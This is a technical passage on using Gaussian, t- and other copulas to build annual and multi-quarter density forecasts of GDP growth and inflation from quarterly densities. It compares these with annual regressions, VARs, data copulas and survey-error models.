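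The next table shows how quickly the two copulas diverge when r = 0.5. For each copula, it gives the probability that the second quarter falls below a percentile given that the first quarter did.

| Percentile | Gaussian copula | t-copula, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 32% | 38% |
| 5th | 24% | 34% |
| 1st | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1th | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

The zero limit matters little for moderately bad outcomes. In the earlier recession example, a t-copula with ν = 4 raises the chance of two negative quarters only from 8.1% to 8.7%. The choice of copula starts to matter for more extreme events. For example, the t-copula makes two quarters in a row below the 1st percentile more than twice as likely. A forecaster can probably ignore the difference when publishing the 10th percentile of annual growth, but not when designing a stress test.

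Drawing from a t-copula adds a step to the Gaussian recipe. After computing the correlated scores Z, the forecaster draws a single W from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, divides every score on the path by √(W/ν), and converts the results to probabilities with the t distribution function. A small W pushes all the quarters on the path away from their medians together. This happens even if R is the identity matrix, so a t-copula with zero correlations is not the independence benchmark. With ν = 4 and r = 0, tail dependence is still 0.08.

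If the Gaussian copula misses tail dependence, extreme values should appear in the same rows of the PIT table more often than the estimated R implies, but short records rarely contain enough extremes to show this. With r = 0.5, both PITs should be below 0.05 in about 1.5 of 121 rows under the Gaussian copula and 2.0 under the t-copula with ν = 4. Since 32 rows are far too few to estimate ν, a forecaster with a short record would do better to try ν = 4 and ν = 10 and see whether the annual percentiles change. If they don't, the Gaussian copula is good enough.

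*Density forecast transformations* finds the Gaussian copula adequate in simulations with skewed, fat-tailed shocks, but these simulations hardly test the copula's assumption of zero tail dependence. If growth passes a fraction ρ of each shock on to the next quarter, and the shocks have the tails of a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, the tail dependence between the one- and two-quarter-ahead forecast errors is ρ⁸/(1 + ρ⁸), or about 5% for ρ = 0.7 and below 0.1% for ρ = 0.4. A self-reinforcing financial crisis could produce much stronger tail dependence.

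The t-copula makes joint booms and joint slumps equally likely, which is a weakness if bad quarters cluster more than good ones. Demarta and McNeil (2005), in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, build a skewed version in which the two tails can differ and a grouped version that allows more varied dependence. Both have more parameters than the t-copula, so they are even harder to estimate from a short macroeconomic record.

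*Understanding inflation*, an October 2026 ECB working paper by Garcia, Gimeno and colleagues, combines a t-copula with option prices to study euro-area inflation at different horizons. The options are inflation caps and floors, which pay out when inflation turns out above or below a set rate. The paper derives a density for the most watched long-term measure, inflation between five and ten years ahead, without using options written on that period. Average inflation in those years is roughly twice the ten-year average minus the five-year average, so its distribution depends on how the two averages move together. The paper finds that inflation risks shifted sharply upwards at all horizons from 2022, but that the risk of persistently high inflation remained contained at the longer ones.

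These densities are risk-neutral, which means they are the probabilities at which the option prices would be fair to an investor who doesn't care about risk. Real investors pay extra for insurance against outcomes they fear, so the densities overstate how likely those outcomes are. Their PITs therefore needn't be uniform even if the market is well informed. The paper shows that a t-copula across horizons is practical, but not that it forecasts macroeconomic data better than a Gaussian one.

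### Correlations that change

With a fixed R, forecast errors at different horizons are linked in the same way in every period. A crisis can change that link even if the economy's persistence stays the same. In the autoregression with ρ = 0.5, suppose the first quarter's shock has three times the usual standard deviation and the second quarter's shock has the usual one. The correlation between the errors one and two quarters ahead then rises from 0.45 to 0.83, because the large shock dominates both errors.

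A lasting change in persistence causes larger errors. Suppose ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the quarterly densities adjust immediately, but R still comes from the old regime. The standard deviation of the four-quarter sum is then 19% too low, and the 90% interval covers 82% of outcomes. The benchmark's interval covers only 68%. If ρ instead falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the outdated R overstates the standard deviation by 24%, while the benchmark understates it by 25% because it ignores the remaining positive correlation.

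Changes in persistence matter less for year-on-year inflation, because overlapping months produce most of the correlation between forecast errors. Raising the autoregressive coefficient of monthly inflation from 0 to 0.4 lifts that correlation only from 0.71 to 0.81 for the first two months of a year, and from 0.96 to 0.98 for the last two.

One way to look for a change in R is to estimate it separately on the two halves of the record. But with 32 independent rows in total, the difference between the two estimates of a correlation of 0.45 has a standard error of 0.28, so only a very large change would be detectable. The rolling window that Mogliani and Odendahl use for inflation drops older data without testing for regime changes.

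Patton models the change directly. For a Gaussian copula between two variables, the correlation at date t is

rₜ = Λ(ω + βrₜ₋₁ + α × mₜ)

where mₜ is the average product of the two normal scores over the previous ten periods, and Λ(x) = (1 − e⁻ˣ)/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the two scores have recently had the same sign, mₜ is positive, and with a positive α the correlation rises. Patton applied this and a version with tail dependence to daily exchange rates of the German mark and the yen against the dollar from 1991 to 2001. The average tail dependence fell from 0.33 to 0.03 after the introduction of the euro in 1999, an example of how abruptly dependence can change.

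Hafner and Manner (2009), in *Dynamic stochastic copula models*, an early version of their 2012 article, let the correlation follow its own random process:

rₜ = tanh(sₜ), with sₜ = a + b sₜ₋₁ + c εₜ

The variable s is unobserved, and ε is a standard normal shock. In Patton's equation, past data fully determine the current correlation, whereas here ε can change it independently of those data. Estimation requires simulation because the likelihood averages over every possible history of s.

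They tested both approaches on simulated samples of 1,000 observations. In one design, the true correlation jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 halfway through. The mean squared error of the estimated correlation was 0.063 for a constant copula, 0.042 for Patton's equation and 0.007 for the random process. When the true correlation was constant, the constant copula was the most accurate, although the random process was almost as good. The comparison favors the random process, because its estimate for each date uses the whole sample, including later observations that a forecaster would not have.

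Varying correlation can also look like tail dependence. If r is 0.2 half of the time and 0.8 the other half, the probability in the table for the 1st percentile is 21%, against 13% for a constant 0.5. Hafner and Manner found something similar in daily returns on the Dow Jones and NASDAQ indices in the 1990s. With a constant parameter, copulas that allow more dependence in losses fitted better than the Gaussian one, but once the parameter could vary, the Gaussian copula fitted best. A forecaster who sees clustered extremes in the PIT table therefore can't tell from them whether to let the correlation vary or use a copula with tail dependence.

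None of this transfers easily to forecast horizons. Patton's equation has three parameters for each correlation, or 18 for four quarters, which is too many to estimate from 32 rows. Hafner and Manner warn that correlations estimated pair by pair may not form a valid matrix with more than two variables. Any such model would also react a year late, because the latest complete row of a four-quarter PIT table is a year old.

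A more realistic option is to let a single parameter vary, such as the ρ in a one-parameter R. Hafner and Manner show how to add an outside variable to the equation for s. That variable could be a measure of financial stress or an indicator for a known change of regime. Mogliani and Odendahl suggest similar extensions but don't test them. They defend the simpler assumption by noting that even flexible vector autoregressions with changing volatility usually don't make the covariances depend on the predictors.

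### Marginals that use different information

Patton extended Sklar's theorem to conditional distributions, such as forecasts made with today's data. The extension requires the marginals and the copula to condition on the same information. Suppose one marginal uses only the predictor W₁, the other uses only W₂, and the copula uses both. Joining them gives the joint distribution conditional on W₁ and W₂ only if each variable's distribution, given its own predictor, does not depend on the other predictor.

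An example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let S be an index of financial stress and O an oil price index, both independent standard normal variables. Growth in each of the next two quarters, measured from its mean, is

Y₁ = −0.3S − 0.3O + ε₁ and Y₂ = −0.3S − 0.3O + ε₂

where the shocks are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The forecaster predicts Y₁ from S alone and Y₂ from O alone. The two forecast errors are −0.3O + ε₁ and −0.3S + ε₂, which are unrelated, so the estimated R is correctly close to the identity matrix.

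Now suppose that S is 2 and O is 0. The forecaster expects a two-quarter sum of −0.6, but anyone who used both predictors in both regressions would expect −1.2. No choice of R corrects the mean. The PITs don't reveal the fault either, because the density for the sum is perfectly calibrated over many dates. It is too wide, with a standard deviation of 0.82 instead of 0.71, and its CRPS is 17% higher than necessary. The fault makes the errors predictable. Here, errors in the sum are negatively correlated with both S and O, so a regression of past annual errors on every predictor used at any horizon would detect the fault if the record is long enough.

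*Density forecast transformations* gives two reasons why breaches should matter little for macroeconomic forecasts. First, direct forecasting models normally use the same predictors at every horizon. Second, when the predictors differ, it is typically because different ones are relevant at each horizon, so leaving out the others does not affect the marginal.

The first reason holds for the GDP application, where every regression uses current growth and the same index of financial conditions. The second is weaker, because the inflation application selects predictors with a lasso, which can drop a useful variable when the sample is short or a similar variable is already in the regression. Judgement can also break the condition, for instance if staff adjust the first two quarters for news that doesn't enter the later densities. The simulations don't test what happens when the condition fails,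 since their forecaster uses only current growth at every horizon and so meets it. Patton recommends testing the condition in each application. For the mark and the yen, past values of one currency added nothing to the forecast of the other.

The simplest remedy is to consider the same candidate predictors at all horizons and keep any that matter at one or more of them. This reduces precision somewhat, but it deals with the problem before the copula is fitted.

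### Reusing the rank order of past paths

A forecaster can also avoid choosing a copula family by using the Schaake shuffle, which copies the pattern of dependence from past sequences. Clark and co-authors described it in 2004 for forecasts of rainfall and temperature. The forecaster takes as many values from each quarterly density as there are past sequences, then arranges them so that their ranks in each quarter match those of the past sequences.

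The next table shows this for two quarters, using five invented past sequences. The forecast values are the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the first two densities in the running example.

| Past sequence | Past growth, two quarters | Ranks | New path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7%, 0.9% | 5, 5 | 1.04%, 1.12% |
| B | −0.5%, 0.1% | 1, 2 | −0.24%, 0.11% |
| C | 0.3%, 0.5% | 3, 4 | 0.40%, 0.69% |
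| D | 0.6%, 0.2% | 4, 3 | 0.66%, 0.40% |
| E | 0.1%, −0.3% | 2, 1 | 0.14%, −0.32% |

In sequence B, first-quarter growth was the lowest of the five and second-quarter growth the second lowest, so the new path gets the lowest value from the first-quarter density and the second-lowest value from the second-quarter density. Each forecast value is used exactly once, so the marginals don't change. If slumps have clustered more than booms, they will also do so in the new paths.

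Ensemble copula coupling, introduced by Schefzik and co-authors in 2013, works the same way but takes the ranks from a model's own simulated paths. A central bank could take the rank order from a vector autoregression's simulated paths and the values from its quantile regressions. The resulting paths would combine the autoregression's estimates of how shocks spread with the quantile regressions' estimates of the risks at each date.

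The original shuffle uses past outcomes, whose dependence differs from that of forecast errors. Inflation was high for years in the 1970s and low for years in the 2010s, so the ranks of past sequences agree closely across horizons even where forecasters had anticipated the level. The shuffle would therefore exaggerate the uncertainty about annual inflation. Using the rows of the PIT table as templates avoids this. *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (Li, Menacho and Rodríguez, 2025) also estimates the joint distribution of PITs across horizons from past forecasts, but uses it to coordinate the widths of prediction intervals.

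A short record is the main limitation. With 32 rows there are only 32 rank patterns, so the 5th percentile of annual growth depends on the worst one or two paths. Drawing the same patterns repeatedly lengthens the simulation but adds no information. A Gaussian copula fills the gaps between past episodes by assumption, which is usually the better choice at this sample size.

### Tests on pretrained forecasting models

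The most recent experiments with these methods involve pretrained time-series models, large neural networks that forecast a new series without re-estimation. Many of these models produce a separate distribution for each horizon, so, like direct forecasts, they don't specify the dependence across horizons. Perez-Diaz and colleagues found that two-thirds of the models they surveyed give only point forecasts or separate parametric distributions.

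Baron and colleagues added a one-parameter Gaussian copula to three such models and compared it with running each model forward one step at a time. On 4,227 daily series, the copula paths had similar or better variogram scores and a better CRPS at longer horizons. Sampling was 4 to 100 times faster. The CRPS gain comes from the marginals, because early errors build up when a model is run forward, so it does not measure the copula's contribution. They did not score independent draws.

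Choi and colleagues isolate the effect of dependence by using the same 10, 50 or 100 forecast values for each series and horizon in every method. The methods differ only in how they combine these values into paths. The study compares independent draws with Gaussian copulas that link horizons, variables or both, and with a version of the Schaake shuffle that uses blocks of past data.

With 100 paths, the shuffle improved the variogram score across horizons by 20.1% on average, almost as much as the Gaussian copula that links horizons (21.6%). The shuffle improved the energy score by 1.8% and the copula improved it by 2.7%. When the methods drew fresh values instead of rearranging a fixed list, and used only 10 paths, the shuffle's energy score was 1.5% worse than that of independent draws.

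Three of the 14 tasks use macroeconomic data: monthly US series, quarterly US series, and a multi-country set called GVAR. The table shows, for 100 paths, how much the copula that links both horizons and variables improves on independent draws.

| Task | Past observations per series | Periods forecast | Forecasts per model | Variogram score across horizons | Energy score | CRPS of the overall average |
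|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US monthly | 558 | 12 | 8 | 34% | 5% | 14% |
| US quarterly | 106 | 8 | 8 | 62% | 9% | 11% |
| GVAR | 98 | 8 | 32 | 31% | 1% | 7% |

The last column is closest to annual growth, although it averages over several variables as well as over time. Modelling the dependence helps in all three tasks, and the quarterly series are about as long as those a macroeconomist would use. The size of the gains probably doesn't carry over to quarterly growth. In the autoregression with ρ = 0.5, the variogram score improves by only 8%, so the series in these tasks are likely to be much more persistent.

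The tests also differ from a central bank's problem in ways that affect the choice of copula. Eight forecasts per model are too few to rank methods that perform almost equally well. The models predict only the 10th to the 90th percentiles, and a formula fills in the tails, so the results can't show whether a t-copula would describe a severe recession better. Choi and colleagues estimate dependence from the history of each series, so the tests don't show how well an R estimated from a few dozen PITs would have done. They also caution that dependence estimated from history can fail after a regime change.

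Estimating R from the history of the series has one advantage for a forecaster who adopts a pretrained model. The model's training data may already include the years that the forecaster would use to build a PIT table. The PITs for those years would then come from forecasts of outcomes the model was trained on, and the correlations between them could be misleading. Until the model has a record of out-of-sample forecasts, a one-parameter R based on the history of the series is safer, provided that the series is not a moving sum such as year-on-year inflation.

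## Other routes to an annual or joint density

Mogliani and Odendahl mostly compare the copula with a benchmark that ignores dependence, which is easy to beat. A central bank could do better than ignoring dependence by forecasting annual growth in one step, running a single model forward quarter by quarter, fitting a copula to the data instead of to past forecasts, or modeling past survey errors at all horizons together.

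### Forecasting the annual figure directly

The simplest alternative is to regress annual-average growth on a predictor. The residuals are errors in annual growth, so their spread already reflects the dependence between quarters, and the forecaster needs neither R nor a table of PITs. The method's performance depends heavily on the predictor.

Last year's annual growth is a poor choice. Take the first-order autoregression with ρ = 0.7, a forecaster at the end of a year, and growth measured from its long-run mean. The best forecast of annual-average growth in the coming year is

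¼Yₜ₋₂ + ½Yₜ₋₁ + 2.05Yₜ

The latest quarter gets so much weight because it has a weight of ¾ in the annual growth being forecast and also helps to predict all four new quarters. In last year's annual growth, it has a weight of only ¼. The largest weight there is on the first quarter of last year, which the best forecast does not use.

*Density forecast transformations* has an exact formula for the cost in a simplified year of two periods, where annual growth is ½Yₜ + Yₜ₊₁ + ½Yₜ₊₂. The mean squared error of a forecast built from the two periods, divided by that of the annual regression, is

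(ρ² + 4ρ + 5)/(6ρ² + 8ρ + 6)

Both errors contain the two future shocks, but the annual regression's error also contains (½ + ρ)εₜ + ½ρεₜ₋₁, which comes from two shocks that had already happened at the time of the forecast. The ratio falls from about 0.8 at ρ = 0.1 to about 0.6 at ρ = 0.7. For growth in the second year, it is very close to 1 for ρ between −0.6 and 0.5, because growth returns to its mean and recent information becomes less useful.

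The formula assumes the regression's slope is ρ². Mogliani and Odendahl point out that least squares does not converge to ρ², because last year's growth is correlated with the error term. This helps the forecaster, since least squares finds the slope with the smallest squared error. With that slope, the ratio runs from 0.82 to 0.60 instead of 0.79 to 0.57.

The ratio compares only the centres of the forecasts. The independence benchmark has the same centre as the copula forecast, so it would beat this regression by the same margin. The result supports using quarterly data but is not evidence for modelling dependence.

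### A better predictor nearly closes the gap

The April 2024 slides for *Density forecast transformations* include a stronger competing method, which regresses annual growth on the latest quarter's growth. The table gives the copula's CRPS divided by that of each competing method in the main simulation, with θ₁ = 0.7 and normal shocks.

| Rival | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence benchmark | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
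| Annual growth regressed on last year's annual growth | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Annual growth regressed on the latest quarter | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Against the latest quarter, the copula still leads by 5% in the first year but has no lead afterwards. The ratios for the quantile-weighted CRPS are the same, so the regression does as well in the tails as in the centre. Its annual densities also look calibrated, since the uniformity test rejects them in 5 to 8% of runs, compared with 6 to 12% for the copula's. With skewed shocks, the copula's lead is 6 to 8% in the first year and 2 to 3% after that.

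Most of the remaining lead with normal shocks is avoidable. Annual growth includes ¼Yₜ₋₂ and ½Yₜ₋₁, which the forecaster already knows, but a regression on the latest quarter alone does not use their values. In the autoregression with ρ = 0.7, this omission by itself gives a ratio of 0.96. The forecaster can close the gap by subtracting the known quarters from the target before running the regression, or by including them as predictors.

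With ordinary least squares, the annual regression and the copula are nearly the same method if every quarterly regression uses the same predictors and the same past dates. The coefficients of the regression for the weighted sum are then exactly the weighted sums of the quarterly coefficients, and the residuals add up in the same way. The annual mean therefore agrees with the quarterly means, and the annual variance equals the one obtained by joining normal quarterly densities with the correlations between their residuals. A forecaster who only needs annual growth gains little from a separate copula step in this case.

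This weakens the case for the copula on accuracy, but not on coherence, meaning agreement between the quarterly and annual forecasts. Central banks rarely meet the conditions for exact agreement. Percentiles do not add up as means do, so a quantile regression for annual growth can disagree with the quarterly quantile regressions even when the predictors are identical. Forecasters also lose exact agreement when they choose different predictors at different horizons, average several models or shift densities towards a staff projection, and survey densities do not come from regressions at all.

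An annual regression also forecasts only one target, and that target changes with the quarter of the forecast because more of the current year is known in September than in March. A bank that publishes every quarter and covers three calendar years needs twelve regressions, and none of them gives the probability of a recession.

An annual quantile regression could do better than the copula in one respect, because it lets the spread of annual growth depend directly on the predictors. If bad quarters cluster more when financial stress is high, the 10th percentile of annual growth will fall faster as stress rises. The regression can capture this effect, but a copula with a fixed R cannot, because it holds the dependence between quarters constant. The simulation cannot show this advantage because its dependence never changes.

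### Running one model forward

In a vector autoregression, or VAR, each variable depends on past values of all the variables, and simulating the system forward produces paths without a copula. The mean, spread and dependence come from one set of equations, so quarterly and annual forecasts always agree. The forecaster needs no record of past forecasts to estimate the dependence. The paths also cover several variables, so the forecaster can examine, for example, how growth would evolve if unemployment rose.

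The disadvantage is that the system has to forecast every predictor. A VAR with four lags has 68 coefficients, including constants, if it has four variables, and 410 if it has ten. It would have 73,035 with the 135 series that Chahad and colleagues tested for the euro area. Bayesian methods make larger systems workable by pulling most coefficients towards simple values, but the forecaster must still specify equations for variables that matter only as predictors. A mistake in those equations also affects every later step of the path.

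Mogliani and Odendahl do not compare the copula's forecasts with a VAR's. Their simulated data come from a two-variable VAR, so a forecaster who estimated that model would be hard to beat, particularly in the first year, when the missing predictor worsens the copula's forecasts most. With real data, nobody knows which variables belong in the model, and either method could forecast better.

### Copulas fitted to the data themselves

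The best evidence on annual densities from simulated paths comes from work that uses a copula in a different role. Smith and Vahey (2013), in *Asymmetric Forecast Densities for U.S. Macroeconomic Variables from a Gaussian Copula Model*, a working paper that became their 2016 article, use one Gaussian copula to link four US variables with each other and with their own past. The variables are GDP growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate. The method has four steps:

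1. Fit a distribution, such as a skew-t, to the whole history of each variable.
2. Turn every past observation into a cumulative probability under that distribution, and then into a normal score.
3. Model the scores of all four variables as a VAR with four lags.
4. Simulate future scores and convert them back into growth, inflation and so on.

The cumulative probabilities in step 2 show where an observation lies in the variable's historical distribution, whereas the PITs that Mogliani and Odendahl use show where it lies in an earlier forecast. This copula therefore both generates and links the quarterly forecasts, so a bank that adopted it would be replacing its forecasting model.

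The copula covers every variable in every quarter, more than 900 values in the 2011 data, which would normally require several hundred thousand correlations. The VAR reduces these to 70 parameters. Smith and Vahey's estimation method also sets parameters to zero when the data don't support them, leaving about 35 of the 70 nonzero in the 2011 model.

A fixed Gaussian copula with skewed marginals can produce forecasts whose spread changes over time. Suppose a normal score of z corresponds to quarterly inflation of 0.6 × exp(0.6z)%, a distribution with a long upper tail, and scores in neighbouring quarters have a correlation of 0.8. After a quarter with 2.0% inflation, the 90% interval for the next quarter runs from 0.9% to 2.8%. After a quarter with 0.3%, it runs from 0.2% to 0.6%. An ordinary VAR with constant shock variances would give both intervals the same width.

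### How the data copula compares with VARs

Smith and Vahey test the model with the data available at each of 146 quarterly forecast dates from 1975 to 2011. They compare it with two Bayesian VARs, one with constant volatility and one with stochastic volatility, which lets the typical size of the shocks drift over time.

The copula with skew-t marginals improves on the constant-variance VAR's CRPS by about 5% for current-quarter growth, 11% for the current-quarter interest rate and 9% for inflation eight quarters ahead, but it brings no gain for growth four quarters ahead. The VAR with stochastic volatility is the best model overall, with a 10% gain for current-quarter growth. The Gaussian copula lets the spread depend on the level of the variables, but it cannot capture a run of quarters with large shocks in both directions.

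Smith and Vahey also build annual-average densities from the simulated paths and compare them with the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The next table gives the CRPS for surveys from 1992 to 2009, by the number of quarters left to forecast. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Growth, 1 quarter left | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | Inflation, 1 quarter left | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
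| Data copula | 0.172 | 0.722 | 1.082 | 0.083 | 0.231 | 0.528 |
| VAR, constant variance | 0.177 | 0.815 | 1.107 | 0.080 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| VAR, stochastic volatility | 0.169 | 0.690 | 1.055 | 0.078 | 0.235 | 0.481 |
| Survey | 0.224 | 0.460 | 0.928 | 0.192 | 0.281 | 0.479 |

Each figure averages only 18 forecasts, and the 2008–09 recession accounts for a large part of the growth scores. Even so, with four quarters of growth to forecast, the survey's CRPS is a third lower than the best model's, while the gap between the best and worst models is only about 15%. The respondents see some data for the current quarter that the models lack. In February 2009, their average forecast for growth in 2009 was already −1.4%, while the three models still forecast growth between 1.5% and 2.5%. The outcome was −2.5%. The models' forecasts caught up with the survey's one quarter later.

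Good information about the near future therefore mattered more than the choice of model. This supports a method that accepts judgemental densities and adds only the dependence, as Mogliani and Odendahl's does. But the table gives no direct evidence about dependence, because the four methods also differ in their forecasts for individual quarters.

The survey does badly when only one quarter is left, mainly because respondents assign probabilities to ranges one percentage point wide, which is much wider than the true uncertainty by then.

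Skewed marginals mattered most for the tails. Forecasts of average 2010 inflation made in 2009 and 2010 put the probability of falling prices as high as 59% with the constant-variance VAR and 38% with stochastic volatility. The probability never exceeded 4.4% with the copula or 8.4% in the survey. Prices actually rose by 0.95%.

When Smith and Vahey used the empirical distribution of past data as the marginal instead of the skew-t, no forecast could fall outside the range of past values, and accuracy was sometimes much worse.

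### Adding changing volatility to the copula

Loaiza-Maya and Smith (2017), in *Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting with a Heteroskedastic Inversion Copula*, address the missing volatility. An inversion copula takes the dependence from an existing model and discards that model's marginals. The Gaussian copula, for example, is the inversion copula of the multivariate normal distribution. Loaiza-Maya and Smith start from a model in which each unobserved series Z is the sum of a slow-moving level and a shock of changing size:

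Zₜ = μₜ + exp(hₜ/2)εₜ

The levels μ of all the series follow a VAR with four lags. Each volatility term h depends on its own previous value, so large shocks tend to follow large shocks. The forecaster simulates Z forward, converts each value to a cumulative probability under the model's marginal distribution, and takes the corresponding quantile of the variable's historical distribution.

Each variable has a parameter that gives the share of the variance of Z that comes from the level. In the 2016 data, this share is 0.98 for unemployment and 0.52 for GDP growth, so changing volatility matters far more for growth. If the share is 1 for every variable, the model reduces to Smith and Vahey's copula.

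The test adds stock market volatility as a fifth variable and runs from 1975 to 2016, again with the data available at the time. The table shows the CRPS for growth and inflation at three horizons.

| Model | Growth, current quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | Inflation, current quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, constant variance | 0.451 | 0.431 | 0.424 | 0.175 | 0.230 | 0.326 |
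| VAR, stochastic volatility | 0.401 | 0.394 | 0.402 | 0.169 | 0.222 | 0.325 |
| Smith and Vahey's copula | 0.396 | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.177 | 0.208 | 0.277 |
| Copula with changing volatility | 0.385 | 0.416 | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.266 |

The new copula beats the VAR with stochastic volatility by 4% for current-quarter growth and by 18% for inflation eight quarters ahead, but it is 6% worse for growth four quarters ahead. All three differences are statistically significant. A forecaster interested mainly in inflation has good reason to consider this model, but the choice is unclear for growth over the coming year. Loaiza-Maya and Smith score each horizon's density separately, so these results do not measure the accuracy of the simulated dependence between quarters.

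The same approach works for a single series. *Inversion Copulas from Nonlinear State Space Models with Application to Inflation Forecasting* (Smith and Maneesoonthorn, 2016) builds three such copulas for US inflation. One comes from a model that switches between two regimes, which allows high and low inflation to persist to different degrees. The estimated chance that inflation stays in the top 5% of its historical distribution from one quarter to the next is 64%, compared with 27% for the bottom 5%. A Gaussian copula would make these two probabilities equal.

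All three copulas give better density scores one quarter ahead than the models they come from. But Smith and Maneesoonthorn fit the models to the whole sample from 1954 to 2013, so the scores measure fit rather than real-time accuracy, and they do not cover longer horizons.

### A copula between countries

A copula of inflation forecast errors can link countries instead of horizons. Charemza, Díaz and Makarova (2015), in *Conditional Term Structure of Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, forecast monthly figures for annual inflation in Canada and the United States up to 24 months ahead. At each horizon, they join the two countries' errors with a Frank copula, a one-parameter family with symmetric tails.

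Three months ahead, the average probability that Canadian core inflation stays between 1% and 3% rises from 79% to 96% when conditioned on US inflation staying in that range. For headline inflation, it rises only from 69% to 73% at three months and from 43% to 44% at 24 months.

Each horizon has its own copula, so nothing connects Canadian inflation in March with Canadian inflation in June, and the method cannot produce a density for a path or an annual average. A Gaussian copula linking both countries across twelve months would need 276 correlations, instead of 66 for one country. That is far too many to estimate freely from the data macroeconomists usually have.

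### Modelling survey errors at several horizons

Some surveys collect point forecasts for several coming quarters but no densities. Mogliani and Odendahl cite Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2020), who model the joint distribution of survey forecast errors with multivariate stochastic volatility. This model gives the spread at each horizon and the dependence between horizons.

One way to see how a record of point forecasts can do this is to split each error into revisions. For a forecast two quarters ahead,

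error = (outcome − forecast made one quarter ahead) + (forecast made one quarter ahead − forecast made two quarters ahead)

Each bracket measures the news that arrived in a single quarter. If the forecasters use all available information, news in different quarters is uncorrelated, so the dependence between horizons arises only because one quarter's news changes several forecasts at once. This is why the first quarter's shock has a weight of 1.875 in the error for the sum in the four-quarter example with ρ = 0.5.

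Working with revisions avoids two problems of the PIT table, where neighbouring rows overlap and the latest complete row for a four-quarter horizon is a year old. Each quarter adds a complete new set of revisions, which is available immediately. Stochastic volatility can therefore widen the forecast soon after a run of large surprises. A copula with a fixed R can do this only if the quarterly densities widen too.

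The approach assumes that forecasters respond fully to news. If they adjust slowly, one quarter's revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction, and a model that treats revisions as uncorrelated makes the annual density too narrow. The method also starts from point forecasts, so it does not use any skewness in current risks that panelists may perceive or a quantile regression may estimate. Mogliani and Odendahl do not test the copula against this method.

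### What each route needs and delivers

| Route | What it needs | What it delivers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula on existing densities | Quarterly densities and a record of 25 to 40 or more past forecasts | Annual densities and paths that agree with the quarterly densities | Usually assumes fixed dependence, estimated from a short record |
| Annual regression | Recent quarterly data and a regression for each target | A density for that target | No paths, and possible disagreement with the quarterly densities |
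| VAR | Equations that forecast every predictor | Paths for several variables | Nearly symmetric densities with normal shocks, and little room for a large set of predictors |
| Data copula | A long history of each variable and heavy computation | Skewed densities and paths for several variables | Replaces the existing forecasts |
| Copula between countries | Forecast errors for both countries at the same horizon | Probabilities for one country given the other | No link between horizons |
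| Survey-error model | Past point forecasts for several horizons | Joint densities centred on the survey, with changing spread | Relies on efficient revisions and ignores current skewness |
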